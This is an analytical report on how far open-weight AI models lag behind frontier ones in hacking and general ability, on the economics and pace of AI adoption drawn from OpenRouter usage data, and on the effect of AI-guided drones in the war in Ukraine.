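Training for public tests explains some of the spread, and task length probably explains more. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attack, as one would expect if small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

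The estimated gap can depend heavily on the choice of index. The blogger scaling01 measured how far Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier on two indexes. The gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a provisional version of Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand and gives 58% to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the pattern of scores, so success on a difficult one counts for more. scaling01 sees the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's as closer to general ability.

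The contrast was starker by October 2026, when Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In the same week, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Users also don't always prefer the model with the higher score. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

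For someone worried about misuse, the most relevant lag is measured on tasks that resemble the harm, preferably long ones that developers couldn't have trained for. For hacking, that suggests a lag in the upper half of AISI's range, about six or seven months. For a company that wants help with routine coding, the lag may already be close to zero.

### Using the lag to forecast

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of the open-weight lag couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If the lag of 4 to 7 months does hold, they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, between early August and early November.

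Kimi K3 came out in July, before the window opened, and fell well short. British and American government testers assessed its cyber capabilities, including its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

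Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was out by late August. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had forecast this, so it isn't a neutral judge. But Epoch AI's separate work broadly supports the claim, both in its index and in an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks.

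The strongest evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with better security than the earlier ones. The two models did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. The lag was about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The simple forecast therefore worked for hacking, and an open-weight model matched even Mythos Preview's successor within about seven months of the April announcement.

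Forecasts based on general ability were more cautious. In July, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3, and extended Chinese developers' trend lines to see when they would reach 161. Moonshot's line reached it on 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from early November to late February, and Z.ai's reached it on 31 December. The line for the best Chinese model at any time, whichever company made it, reached it in March 2027. These dates imply a forward-looking gap of 8.6 to 11 months, roughly twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3.

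The difference comes from the companies' rates of improvement. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year and Anthropic's by 25. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short, so at Moonshot's rate it needed almost five more months, on top of the three that had passed since April. When the leader is improving faster than the follower, a backward-looking lag underestimates how long the follower will take to reach a score the leader already has.

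Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, made a bolder prediction, reported in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* in June 2026, that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. The newest Fable at the time was Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If that was also true of version 5, then Kimi K3.1 Pro's draw with Mythos 5 means that an open-weight model did rival Fable 5 at hacking before the end of the year. However, Moonshot made that model, not Z.ai, and the indexes disagree about whether an open-weight model rivaled Fable 5 overall.

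By then Fable 5 was no longer at the frontier. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, within days of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights. In Toner's terms, Tang's prediction largely came true for hacking if "Fable" means a fixed-capability target, Fable 5, but failed if it means Anthropic's best model at the time. The first reading matters more to defenders, because a hospital's old software doesn't get harder to attack when Anthropic releases a better model.

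If AISI's range of 4 to 7 months holds for Mythos 5.2, an open-weight model should match its hacking ability between March and June 2027. Developers could delay that by limiting their models' hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so either the cut was modest or much of a model's hacking skill comes from general programming ability. If the second explanation is mostly right, open-weight developers will find it hard to limit hacking ability while competing on code.

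## Which models firms and individuals use, and what slows adoption

Firms may keep using a closed model they know even after an open-weight model catches up with it, and many people never try the strongest model they already have access to. AI's economic effect therefore depends on adoption as well as on how quickly capabilities get cheaper.

### Four stages from invention to economic effect

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor made adoption central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They restated the argument later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Slides from Narayanan's talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage.

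Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. They tend to work on the same few ideas, which can delay the next breakthrough. Companies then build products, such as an AI code editor, but a model that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell. A language model can pass the bar exam, but that doesn't show it can do a lawyer's daily work. Early adopters need time to learn what a product is good for and whether it is safe. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to change, which often requires many people to cooperate. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. An invention's economic effects can therefore come long after the invention itself, and Narayanan expects AI's largest effects to take decades.

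Making a model available is only a small part of getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the electrification of factories, a history the publisher Tim O'Reilly retells from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one giant electric motor but kept the old system of shafts and belts, so productivity barely moved. The gains came decades later, when a new generation of entrepreneurs and engineers gave each machine its own small motor and arranged the floor around the flow of work. The gains from steam were also slow, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that they came only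 after 1830.

O'Reilly adds that the factories stopped generating their own power and bought it from a central grid. In the same way, a small firm can use AI throughout its business by renting a frontier model in someone else's data centre. The history of electrification is a good reason to expect widespread use to matter more than invention, but it doesn't show that the widely used model will be a small or open-weight one.

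The main reply is that AI might do much of the work of adoption itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. It could connect itself to a firm's old software, learn the firm's procedures and rewrite them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports that some companies already write very little code by hand and that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. It grants that they may be right about slow diffusion, but argues that slow institutions reveal little about how unusual the technology is. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the Industrial Revolution may be a poor guide to machines that can think, because its machines replaced muscle power and left the thinking to people.

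Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The objection they are answering seems strongest for the middle stages, where much of the delay comes from engineering and learning, and weaker for laws, liability and incentives inside firms. O'Reilly describes an employee who works out how to automate half of her own job and has strong reasons not to tell anyone. New firms that start with AI could avoid some of these internal obstacles and take business from older ones, much as new entrepreneurs did with electricity, but they would still need licences and customers' trust.

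### Shares of tokens, money and users

The best public evidence on which models people choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of open and closed models and switch between them by changing one line of code. Nagle and Yue used its records in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. MIT Sloan reports that closed models accounted for almost 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of spending over five months of 2025, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models.

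Token shares have changed a great deal since then. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses more than two years of OpenRouter's internal records and finds that open-weight models had 48% of tokens by mid-April 2026, but only 15% of spending. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23% of tokens by late July. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an undated post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, puts open-weight models at 69% of the tokens he could classify.

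| OpenRouter, period | Models counted | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week of 2024 (Borri and colleagues) | Open-weight | 84% | 48% |
| May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | Open-weight | About 20% | About 4% |
| Week of 13 April 2026 (Borri and colleagues) | Open-weight | 48% | 15% |
| Week of 20 July 2026 (Taboga) | All except the four US developers' closed models | 77% | No estimate |

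The first row matters little because the marketplace was tiny at the time. The last row somewhat overstates the open-weight share because it includes closed models from other companies. Even so, cheap models now process most of the text on this marketplace, while expensive ones still earned most of the money in April. The four American developers' closed models processed nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, so open-weight models gained share mainly by growing faster.

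Price explains the gap between the two columns. The April shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about five times as much as one from an open-weight model. Neither column measures useful work well, though. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, against a median of 63 million for other models, and a wordier model gets a larger token share without doing more work. Spending, by contrast, understates the work done by cheaper models. If a firm moves a routine job to a model at a fifth of the price and gets the same result, its spending on that job falls by 80%.

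Ranking developers by number of users gives yet another order. Between January 2024 and January 2026, about 2.1 million OpenRouter accounts tried a DeepSeek model for the first time, compared with 0.5 million for Anthropic's models. But Anthropic kept a larger share of its new accounts from the sixth week onwards. Over a similar period, spending became more concentrated among a few developers, although token use became more evenly spread.

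OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, by Borri and colleagues' estimate. Google alone reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, about 32 times as many as OpenRouter. People who choose a marketplace built for switching between models are probably more willing than most to try open-weight ones. OpenRouter's figures leave out chatbot users and large companies with negotiated contracts, and both groups probably use mostly closed models. But the figures also leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, and nobody knows how many tokens that adds.

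Developers' finances are consistent with OpenRouter's spending figures. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026. Anthropic spent more than 30 times that amount on computing in the third quarter alone, although some of the money may have come from investors rather than customers. Moonshot's revenue understates the use of its models, because other companies can host them and keep the revenue.

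Not all closed models are frontier models, so these shares don't directly measure how much business the strongest models get. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures this more directly by tracking individual versions on OpenRouter. It counts a version as frontier if it was among the most capable 10% on sale when it arrived. The typical frontier version loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks, and newer versions from rival developers take about four-fifths of what it loses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Many of the highest-spending buyers evidently want the newest models and switch to them quickly.

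The ChatGPT figures suggest individuals behave differently. Most users had cheap access to a leading developer's service but used its weaker default model.

### Why some buyers pay for the stronger model

Nagle and Yue found that people often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They estimated that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year. Taboga thinks buyers are paying for more than the model. A bank or hospital may need guarantees about how a supplier handles data, and a company it can hold liable. Firms have also spent time connecting tools such as Claude Code to their systems, and would have to redo some of that work if they switched. But the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

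Price alone seems to have little influence on which models people use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That probably understates how much buyers care about price, because cheaper models are often weaker. When Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar capability, a 10% lower price was associated with a share about 7% larger, though those models may still differ in ways that the benchmarks miss.

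How much buyers care about capability depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues estimated how a model's share changes when it is one standard deviation more capable, about the improvement in the average model in paid use over a year. In data up to May 2025, its share was about 21 times as large for programming but only 1.7 times as large for trivia, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. In data up to October 2026, the effects are smaller for every use, but the effect is still largest for programming and smallest for trivia. Frontier versions lost half of their programming share in nine weeks, while their translation share did not fall in the first year. Trivia and translation are probably closer to a performance ceiling, where last year's model is good enough.

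Errors are expensive in programming because somebody has to find them, and because long tasks offer many chances to make one. Take the two models from the earlier example of long tasks, which fail on 1% and 0.1% of steps, and give them a job of 50 steps. The cheap model costs $1 per attempt and completes the job 60.5% of the time. The stronger one costs $6 and succeeds 95.1% of the time. An employee spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, always notices a failure, and starts again from scratch. The expected cost of a finished job is the cost of one attempt and one check, divided by the chance of success:

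- Cheap model: ($1 + $20) / 0.605 = $34.71
- Stronger model: ($6 + $20) / 0.951 = $27.33

The stronger model has a higher price but costs about 21% less per finished job. That result depends on the cost of checking the work. If automatic tests could do it for free, the cheap model would cost $1.65 per finished job and the stronger one $6.31. The two break even when a check costs a little under $8. The result also depends on the length of the job. For a job with five steps and a tenth of the costs, the cheap model costs $2.21 and the stronger one $2.61. The example also assumes that the employee catches every mistake. If some reached customers, the stronger model would compare even more favorably.

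A model with more expensive tokens can cost less to run if it uses fewer of them, even before counting the cost of checking its work. According to Taboga's figures, tokens for xAI's closed model Grok 4.5 cost about 40% more than those for the open-weight GLM-5.2, but running the same set of tests cost $640 with Grok and $712 with GLM-5.2.

Open-weight models also aren't always much cheaper. In July 2026, Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less per token than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. Buyers of Kimi K3 are therefore choosing differently from buyers of V4 Flash, although both count towards the open-weight share.

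### Effects on the wider economy

A study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. From this, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults misses AI that companies build into their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users. The survey is also more than two years old, and the gain may be considerably larger now.

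The survey came just before the release of o1-preview, so any gain in August came from models that would look weak today, though some had been at the frontier when people began using them. If the estimate is roughly right, capabilities that are now old and cheap were enough to produce a small but measurable effect.

Employment can also hold up long after AI becomes good at a job's main task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, since the expected growth doesn't seem to be due to radiologists being better than AI at some particular task.

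More recent evidence comes from the stock market. Borri and colleagues ranked American companies by how closely their share prices followed weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the top fifth of companies returned 0.60 percentage points a week more than the bottom fifth. The difference fell to 0.34 points when they left out weeks with major model releases, which they take as a sign that a significant part of the effect built up gradually. But there were 29 major releases in the 108 weeks, so more than half of the total gain seems to have come in about a quarter of the weeks. The difference was larger when they measured use of closed models (0.52 points) than when they measured use of open-weight ones (0.23 points).

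This suggests that investors expect new frontier models to matter for companies' future profits. But investors can be wrong, and share prices can rise years before companies' output does. Hardware spending also reflects what customers expect to gain from AI, rather than what they have already gained. The chipmaker NVIDIA's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Hosts of open-weight models need such chips too, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from frontier developers.

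The growth of AI agents is better evidence that new models create new uses. Requests in which a model calls an outside tool, such as a web browser, accounted for almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 and about half by April 2026. Organisations had little time to adapt in that time, so better models and better software around them probably explain much of the rise. However, developers are unusually quick to adopt AI, and tokens are a poor measure of economic value.

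The effects of new models are hard to separate from those of the spread of older ones because the two often combine in the same system. Zhang and colleagues found that model versions lose share within applications as developers replace them with newer ones. A firm that built a customer-service system around a 2024 model may therefore run it on a 2026 model today. The firm has spent two years learning to use the system, and the new model makes it more reliable. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would need to compare firms that upgraded with similar firms that kept the old model.

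## Small vision models on drones in Ukraine

The guidance module on a Ukrainian attack drone is nothing like a frontier model, so the kind of AI involved is easier to identify than in a firm's software. Estimating how much of the drones' effect comes from AI is harder, because cheap airframes, mass production and skilled pilots all contribute.

### What the software does

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. Many vehicles carry jammers, so a drone may lose its link just as it nears its target.

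NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a moving car and selected it on his screen. Once the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew the rest of the way by itself. The module takes over for about the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that this AI is very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude, and compared his drones to calculators.

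Terminal guidance can be even simpler. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone whose software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor and instead follows a moving shape that stands out from the background. That is enough when a person has already picked the target, and a more capable model would add little because the software already does this task nearly as well as possible.

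A drone that finds its own targets has a much harder job, because it must search an area, distinguish a military truck from a bus, and choose a target without anybody checking. CSIS thinks Russia has probably used such a drone, the V2U, in combat. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could still have reached them. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment. In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected the target themselves, but V2Us probably still had modems then, so an operator may have been involved.

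The same drone can wait for an operator's confirmation or choose its own target, depending on whether its radio works. The Insider's *General AI* describes the Hornet, a longer-range drone from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its software ranks possible targets for an operator, who confirms one. If the Hornet loses contact, it selects a target and attacks without confirmation. That account is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, which states that a human operator makes the final decision on targets.

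### Prices, hit rates and tests

The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of an FPV drone with TFL-1 in September 2025. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) gives the price as 18,500 hryvnias and converts it to $382. United24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning* gives $448, which is more likely to be right because it matches the exchange rate Hubina uses elsewhere in the same article. Azhnyuk said the module had made strikes two to four times as effective and added 10% to the cost.

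To see how this would affect the cost of a hit, suppose an ordinary drone costs $400 and hits its target 20% of the time. These base values are invented.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit | Hits from ten drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI guidance | $400 | 20% | $2,000 | 2 |
| Guidance doubles the hit rate | $440 | 40% | $1,100 | 4 |
| Guidance quadruples the hit rate | $440 | 80% | $550 | 8 |
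| Guidance just pays for itself | $440 | 22% | $2,000 | 2.2 |

Guidance only has to raise the hit rate from 20% to 22% to cover its cost (last row), so the module would be worth buying even if The Fourth Law's figures are greatly exaggerated. The extra hits also make better use of pilots' time, which is valuable to an army short of soldiers.

Not every unit can increase its hits two to four times. A unit that already hits 60% of its targets can't double that rate, and only a unit that hits 25% or less can quadruple its rate. The gain also depends on why drones miss. Suppose that out of every 100 drones, 20 hit, 40 lose their link to jamming in the last stretch, and 40 fail for other reasons, such as a fault or gunfire. If guidance made half of the jammed drones hit, the number of hits would double, and if it made all of them hit, the number would triple. If jamming stopped only 10 drones,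 perfect guidance would raise the number of hits from 20 to at most 30.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of TFL-1. The nearest outside figure is for AI navigation in general, from CSIS's study of Ukrainian drones, which found that it raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold, so the numbers are clearly rough. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, so some of the successes may be near misses.

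Ukraine's army probably has better data. According to Hubina, soldiers earn extra points for each confirmed strike with a TFL-1 drone and can spend them on equipment. A point is worth about 10,000 hryvnias, more than half the price of the drone, so crews have a good reason to report these strikes. But crews may save guided drones for the easiest or hardest targets, which would distort a comparison with ordinary drones. A proper test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to crews and count every launch, including failures.

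Video of a successful strike is poor evidence that AI guided the drone. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero has credited its Lancet drone with hitting fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest that AI handled the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### How much of the effect comes from AI

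Drones now carry out most strikes in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put their share at over 95% in September 2026, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. In February, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had put drones at a lower share, about 60% of the firepower used along the front, and artillery at about 40%, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's combat drone effectiveness jumps*. The two men may have been counting different things, and the drones' share may have risen between February and September.

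Neither figure is strong evidence of AI's impact, because drones became important before many of them had any AI. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine's armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones the country produced that year.

The share has certainly grown since then, but there doesn't seem to be a public count for late 2026. In September 2025, Azhnyuk expected most drones at the front to have systems like his within six to nine months. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes AI guidance as widespread on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range ones from 2026, but gives no percentage. The Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. It aims to put computer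 vision and AI on every drone at the front, so some still lacked them at that point.

The best clue comes from fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming without AI. Each trails a long, thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so it sends out no radio signal to jam. By September 2026, these drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. Few of them probably also carry AI guidance, because they have less need for it. If so, no more than about 30% of the National Guard's drones had it, and Azhnyuk's forecast probably failed there. Other units may rely more on AI, since StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, put the fibre-optic share at only 32% of all Ukrainian drones in April.

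A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a half of attack drones across Ukraine had AI guidance by late 2026. If guidance multiplies the hit rate by m for a share s of drones, and those drones would otherwise have hit as often as the rest, total hits rise by a fraction s × (m − 1).

| Share of drones with AI guidance | Extra hits if guidance doubles the hit rate | Extra hits if it quadruples the hit rate |
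| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% (2024) | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 150% |

On these assumptions, AI made almost no difference to the total in 2024 but may make a large difference now. Mass production probably still matters more. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* puts Ukraine's output at 1.5 million drones in 2024 and nearly five million in 2025, with a goal of up to ten million in 2026. The increase from 2024 to 2025 alone would have more than tripled the number of hits if nothing else had changed. The table also somewhat overstates AI's effect, because without AI some units would have switched to fibre-optic drones and got many of the same hits.

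Cables have drawbacks that leave room for AI. Their weight forces drones to carry a smaller explosive charge and shortens their flights. They also don't work for "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks AI guidance on these drones could prove decisive, and reports that they began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026. Satellite links also helped. Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, notes that one Ukrainian corps greatly extended the range of its middle-strike drones by fitting them with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. It is hard to say how much damage the drones would have done to the convoys with only one of the two technologies.

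### Russian drones and the attack on Kyiv

Russia has also had more success with simple AI than with ambitious systems. Volunteers began building the Molniya drone in garages, mostly out of foam, plywood and ordinary electronics. The government then paid for mass production, and every mass-produced version now comes with basic AI guidance. CSIS puts the original price at about $300, rising to about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite connection. The Lancet, which has similar capabilities, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million in total, compared with $20 million for the Lancets.

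From 2021 the drone company Kronshtadt promoted swarms in which a large drone would direct up to ten smaller ones, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone used them in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Its problems included debt, sanctions and the loss of an investor, so Kronshtadt's case is better evidence against overambitious engineering than against powerful AI models.

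Sanctions did less to stop the cheaper drones. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and more than half, including 57% of the processors, came from companies headquartered in the United States. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics. Toner's doubts about keeping a handful of chips away from someone seem to apply here. A rule based on training computation would not cover such small models.

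AI guidance has since spread to the larger drones Russia uses to attack cities. The first confirmed combat use of a Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera and an AI module was in June 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. In 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which finds and strikes targets on its own.

On 2 December 2026, Russian drones attacked Kyiv in daylight, killing 10 people and injuring 59 (Heins, 2026, *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10*). Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the drones used an autonomous guidance system, and that such systems run on cheap, widely available parts, including a small computer that costs about $100.

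Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky on military technology, told the Financial Times that when Ukraine jams one of these drones, the standard program keeps looking for a target for as long as the drone has fuel, while another program makes it strike anywhere (Skuratov, 2026, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами*). Jamming used to be a fairly safe way to protect a city from drones that depended on outside signals, but against these drones it may only change which building they hit. Beskrestnov also said that jamming can't redirect them and that all the missiles that work against them are imported (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*).

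Nobody has shown how many of the ten deaths were due to AI. Russia was killing people in Ukrainian cities with drones long before it had this guidance. Without the guidance, jamming would probably have sent some of the drones off course, but a drone that goes off course over a city can also kill. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He thinks Russia is partly using the city to calibrate its guidance. That would help explain why Russia attacks by day, when its drones are less effective, but so would a wish to frighten people.

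### Language models in military planning

The argument for frontier models in this war is that they could improve planning at headquarters. A guidance module only improves the chances of the drone that carries it, while a good plan can improve the results of every drone in an operation. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shahed drones from 83% to 91% in six months. At 91%, nine of every 100 drones get through, so a plan that got nine more through would double the number that arrive without any change to the drones. Planning and guidance can also multiply each other's effects, since planning improves the choice of targets and guidance improves the chance of hitting them.

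Both sides use AI for this kind of work. Hunder reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that Ukraine already has AI tools in its command systems. In April, a senior Ukrainian air defence commander told him he worried that Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks could greatly reduce the time needed to prepare each attack.

The American software company Palantir supplies some of Ukraine's tools. According to The Insider, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects large language models to military data. An operator asks a question, and the software proposes several courses of action and forecasts their likely results. Language models can also summarise large amounts of intelligence for commanders. Fedorov has said that Palantir's systems help analyse and plan long-range strikes inside Russia. Since March 2026, Ukraine has regularly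 reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front.

This is weaker evidence for frontier models than it may seem. Most of Palantir's work in Ukraine seems to be combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors, which doesn't require a language model. It is also unclear which language models the company's platform uses there, or whether anyone relies on them to choose targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency plans long-range drone attacks with a platform called PRISMA, which analyses where Russian defences stopped earlier drones and can process thousands of routes at once. But ordinary optimisation software could do much of that.

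The best-documented tool for analysing targets also uses narrow vision models. The software marks enemy equipment in drone video from along the front, which flows into a Ukrainian system called Delta. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that the software finds 70% of the equipment visible in the video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each piece. The models learn from five million labelled battlefield frames. No frontier laboratory could get such data from the internet, so a more capable general model wouldn't necessarily do the job better.

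Russia has largely given up on competing to build the most advanced AI models. Its developers adapt open-weight models for government and military use, such as Meta's Llama, China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and those of the French company Mistral. CSIS attributes this partly to Russia's limited access to computing power and foreign research. If open-weight models stay within a year of the best closed ones, Russian planners may not be at much of a disadvantage, at least on tasks that last year's best models could handle.

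Planning may not be such a task for long. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that he expects a "war of operating systems" within three to five years if the fighting continues. Each side would have a single network that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command, and people might struggle to keep up with the recommendations. A plan has to beat the enemy's plan, so a small lead could matter a lot, as it does in trading. This is the best reason to think that frontier models will matter more in war than they have so far. However, Tsvok expects the advantage to go to the system that has more data and interprets it better, and only the interpretation depends on a strong model.

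### Dependence on a few suppliers

An army that rents its technology can also lose access to it. Ukraine's drones rely heavily on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, for video and control over long distances. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that on the night of 14 October, SpaceX restricted some Ukrainian accounts without warning, at the request of the White House. The service later recovered, but in November Zelensky said Starshield was again failing on anything moving faster than 161 kilometres an hour.

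That speed is too slow for much of what Ukraine does with the system. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly only half as fast as before. Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 can reach 600 kilometres an hour, and Zelensky said some Russian drones had got through because Ukraine's interceptors couldn't reach them in time. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) takes its title from a Ukrainian official's description of the November cap. The analyst Rob Lee told Altman that Russia was shooting down more middle-strike drones because they had to fly slowly, but that it was too early to judge the effect on the war.

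SpaceX denied all this and told Altman that "there has been no change". After the October restrictions, Musk said the limits were a matter for the US government, but the Wall Street Journal reported that he gave the order himself. Some Ukrainian officials saw the November cap as pressure during peace talks. Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place.

Starshield isn't an AI model, so the episode is only indirect evidence about frontier AI. But a closed model has the same weakness for an army, because its developer or the developer's government can restrict it during a war. Chips and downloaded models don't have this weakness. The American companies whose processors turn up in Russian drones can't switch them off, and a TFL-1 module works without any connection to its maker. An army may therefore prefer a weaker model that it controls to a stronger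 one that it rents.

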